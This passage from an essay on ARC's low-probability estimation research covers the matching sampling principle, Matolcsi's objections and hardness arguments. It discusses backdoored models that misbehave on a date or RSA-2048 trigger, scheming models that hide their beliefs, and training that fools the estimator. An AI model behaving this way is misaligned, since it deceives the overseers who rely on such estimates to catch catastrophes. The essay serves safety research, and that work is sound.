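In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester would have to write documents that convince the model that it is 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. An estimator that reads the weights might instead detect the branch that responds to the date. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about when such estimators exist.

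In the principle, a network M with parameters θ takes two random bit strings, a context c and an input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x. ARC conjectures that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the cost of about 1/ε² runs of the network.
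- On average over c, its squared error is at most that of 1/ε² random samples: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

Without the context, π could contain the answer. G cannot be accurate for every c, because c might encode an arbitrary program and π has to be written before c is known.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, G must derive its estimate from the network's structure and may not assume that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried. Suppose π gives no reason to expect a nonzero average output, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs that G tries. G should then return 100/2^n, whereas sampling would return 1.

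ARC's main argument is that any large deviation from a simple estimate must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, while a gate-by-gate calculation gives 50 per cent. With 2^100 inputs, that gap is too large to be chance. The cause may be that several gates share inputs, and π can then specify the correlation. Or the output may depend on only ten of the bits, and π can identify them so that G can check all 1,024 cases. If G has time to check only half of them, it can assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1 and still do at least as well as sampling.

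The limit on the length of π rests on a similar intuition. ARC considers it an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more independent structure than its own size. It also expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure it can use. For example, if an output requires three independent conditions of probability 10^-6 each, three million samples are enough to estimate its probability of 10^-18.

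The principle guarantees very little for rare outputs because, as with the random half-spaces, answering zero already meets the error bound whenever 1/ε² samples would be too few to include the event. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point using the example of a combination lock. The principle is therefore consistent with the NP-hardness of estimating independent sets to small relative error. Its value for rare outputs depends on the hope that the estimator can use structure to do better than the bound requires.

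ARC also has a "train and explain" version of its principle, because an explanation is useful only if it can be found. For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into parameters, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant times as long as T. The error bound holds on average over both s and c. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time.

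ARC has begun to study this version on networks with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and a trained second layer. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work for arbitrary second-layer weights, because the largest cumulants may have high order. Instead, the explanation consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and the estimator uses them to compute the cumulants of the output. ARC believes that E can learn these coefficients alongside training, but summing the resulting series efficiently was an open problem when ARC described the work.

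### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the programme can succeed. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), he gives the example of estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that sentence in countless unlikely ways, and he considers it clearly impossible to estimate their total probability reliably.

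A language model gives the probability of each next token, so for any sampled story we can calculate the probability that those five words come next. Averaging these probabilities over many stories gives a positive estimate even if no sampled story ends with them. But a few very unusual stories may account for most of the total, and a sample would miss them. His objection still holds for those stories, though the methods for longer texts may help find them.

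Matolcsi's second objection is that the probability of a rare output can depend on correlations in people's prompts that the weights may not reflect. Suppose a model misbehaves if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10^-12. If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10^-4, or 25 million times larger.

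According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that an estimator only needs to know as much about such correlations as the model does. After a year at ARC, he still could not explain what that standard means. If it means extracting a probability that a scheming model uses in its planning, he thinks this is just the older problem of finding out what a model believes when the model does not want to reveal it.

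Hilton also considers a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. If the inputs are random pairs of 1,024-bit numbers, the trigger has a probability of about 2^-2047. Even a perfect estimate of this probability would be too small to guide training, so the developer, without knowing the factors, would have to construct a distribution that makes the trigger more likely. Hilton suggests describing a distribution implicitly, for example as "all inputs whose hash starts with many zeros", but no published estimator can handle such a description for a trained network.

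Matolcsi also reads the transformer experiments as a negative result for ARC, because importance sampling beat the method inspired by ARC's ideas. ARC concedes the result in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* and adds that more advanced sampling methods, which it did not try, might have done even better. ARC remains interested in extrapolation because that approach does not need an example of the bad output. It recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its programme.

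### Advice from the training process

ARC's later work addresses some of these objections. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's own views, describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to the weights. An estimator would use this record as advice, and the developer would then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

The researcher hopes to turn worst-case instances into average-case ones. A network that would be very unusual under random Gaussian weights may be typical of some other distribution. If the advice describes that distribution, an estimator that works on its typical members may also work on this network. Such a description can be short. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all the weights of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human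 games. Recomputing those weights takes a great deal of time, however, so the researcher suggests a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

His reason for recording structure during training, instead of analysing the finished weights, is that the weights could be obfuscated. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. He describes it as hiding everything except a program's input-output behaviour, but that is a stronger property than the standard definition requires, and it is known to be impossible for some programs. Even the weaker form could defeat an analysis of the finished weights. If obfuscation is the last step of training, an explaining algorithm with access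 to the whole process can copy the plain program before that step, while an outsider who receives only the finished network cannot.

Watching the training helps an estimator only if the training process contains the information the estimator is missing. Suppose a training algorithm picks a random MAX-CUT problem, builds Sly's graph from it and writes the edge-checking network directly into the weights. The algorithm never computes the maximum cut, so an observer has no cut to record. An estimator with small relative error would then have to solve typical instances of that random problem, so whether it succeeds depends on how hard MAX-CUT is for that distribution of graphs.

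Under the plan, the ARC researcher would learn the distribution of real inputs from samples, because nobody optimized the world to deceive the developer, and use mechanistic reasoning only for the model. This partly answers the objection about the three properties, if the samples contain enough information about their correlation. He acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on this problem. ARC also does not fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure as advice, and he would regard continued failure on such examples as a serious warning sign.

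### Finding an input and estimating its probability

One argument for low probability estimation is that it may be possible even when finding an input that produces the rare output is not. Hilton presents estimation as a relaxation of the search for a trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a hash function with 256-bit outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

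With 512 random input bits, a random function sends about 2^256 inputs to each output, with fluctuations of around 2^128. The estimate 2^-256 would then have a tiny relative error. This argument is plausible but heuristic, since nobody has proved that SHA-256 behaves like a random function.

For independent sets, by contrast, finding an input that makes the edge-checking network fire is trivial, because the network always fires when every input is off. But estimating how often it fires is NP-hard above λ_c. Together, the two examples imply that for a fixed input distribution, neither task is easier in general. This is an inference from the two cases, not a published theorem, and it assumes that the hash function is secure and that NP ≠ RP.

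The input distribution also matters, because an estimator that is accurate on enough distributions can be used to find triggers. Suppose an estimator has small relative error on every distribution that fixes some input bits and leaves the rest random. It then returns zero only when no setting of the random bits gives a trigger. To find a trigger, we set the first bit to 0, keep that choice if the estimate is positive, and otherwise change it to 1. Repeating this for each bit of a 512-bit input finds a trigger, or shows that none exists, with at most 513 estimates.

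For SHA-256, the random-function estimate must fail at some point in this procedure. Once only 200 bits are free, the chance that a random function maps any of the 2^200 remaining inputs to the given output is about 2^-56. The true probability is therefore almost certainly zero, while the estimate is still 2^-256. ARC's training plan relies on an adversary that chooses distributions that make catastrophe more likely. As the adversary narrows the distribution, the estimator's task gets closer to finding the trigger.

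### Does training produce hard instances?

The hard edge-checking networks are worst-case instances, built from graphs chosen to make them hard. Other graphs of the same degree can be easy at the same activity, as typical random regular bipartite graphs are.

Training could still produce a hard instance, because the firing probability depends only on the function a network computes. If a network learned to recognize the independent sets of one of Sly's graphs perfectly, its firing probability would be as hard to estimate as the original network's, whatever its weights. Even rare mistakes could remove this difficulty, though. If the true probability is 10^-35 and the trained network also fires by mistake on one input in a million, its firing probability is about 10^-6, which sampling can easily estimate.

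An experiment could test this by training networks to recognize independent sets on graphs with degrees below and above the threshold. The graphs would have to be small enough for their independent sets to be counted exactly. If the networks learned the rule, and the estimators' relative errors grew much faster with graph size above the threshold than below it, training would have reproduced at least the pattern expected of hard instances. Errors that stayed small would be evidence against this, but only for the graphs and sizes in the experiment.

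For ordinary language models, one could run Markov chains such as MHIS from many starting inputs. If the chains settled in separate groups of inputs and gave different estimates, those groups would resemble the phases of the hard-core model. Dorman and colleagues already discard samples from biases at which their chains disagree. Disagreement between chains would not be enough to establish hardness, because local chains are also slow for the Ising ferromagnet, yet Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm approximates its partition function efficiently. Hardness would also require many groups whose interactions compete, as in Sly's construction.

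In Wu and Hilton's results, the average loss rose between 1 and 4 layers from 1.70 to 2.16 for QLD and from 1.37 to 1.92 for ITGIS, but changed little for MHIS. This does not show a threshold, because three small models are too few to extrapolate from, and a method can become less accurate on larger models without the problem itself becoming hard.

Training against an estimator could create difficult cases even if ordinary training does not. An optimizer can lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe by making the catastrophe rarer or by making the estimate too low. Matolcsi raises this concern about ARC's plan. To check for it, a developer could hold out from training some behaviours that are just common enough to measure by sampling. The developer could then compare their true and estimated probabilities before and after training. If the estimates fell much further than the true probabilities,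 training would be selecting networks on which the estimator fails.
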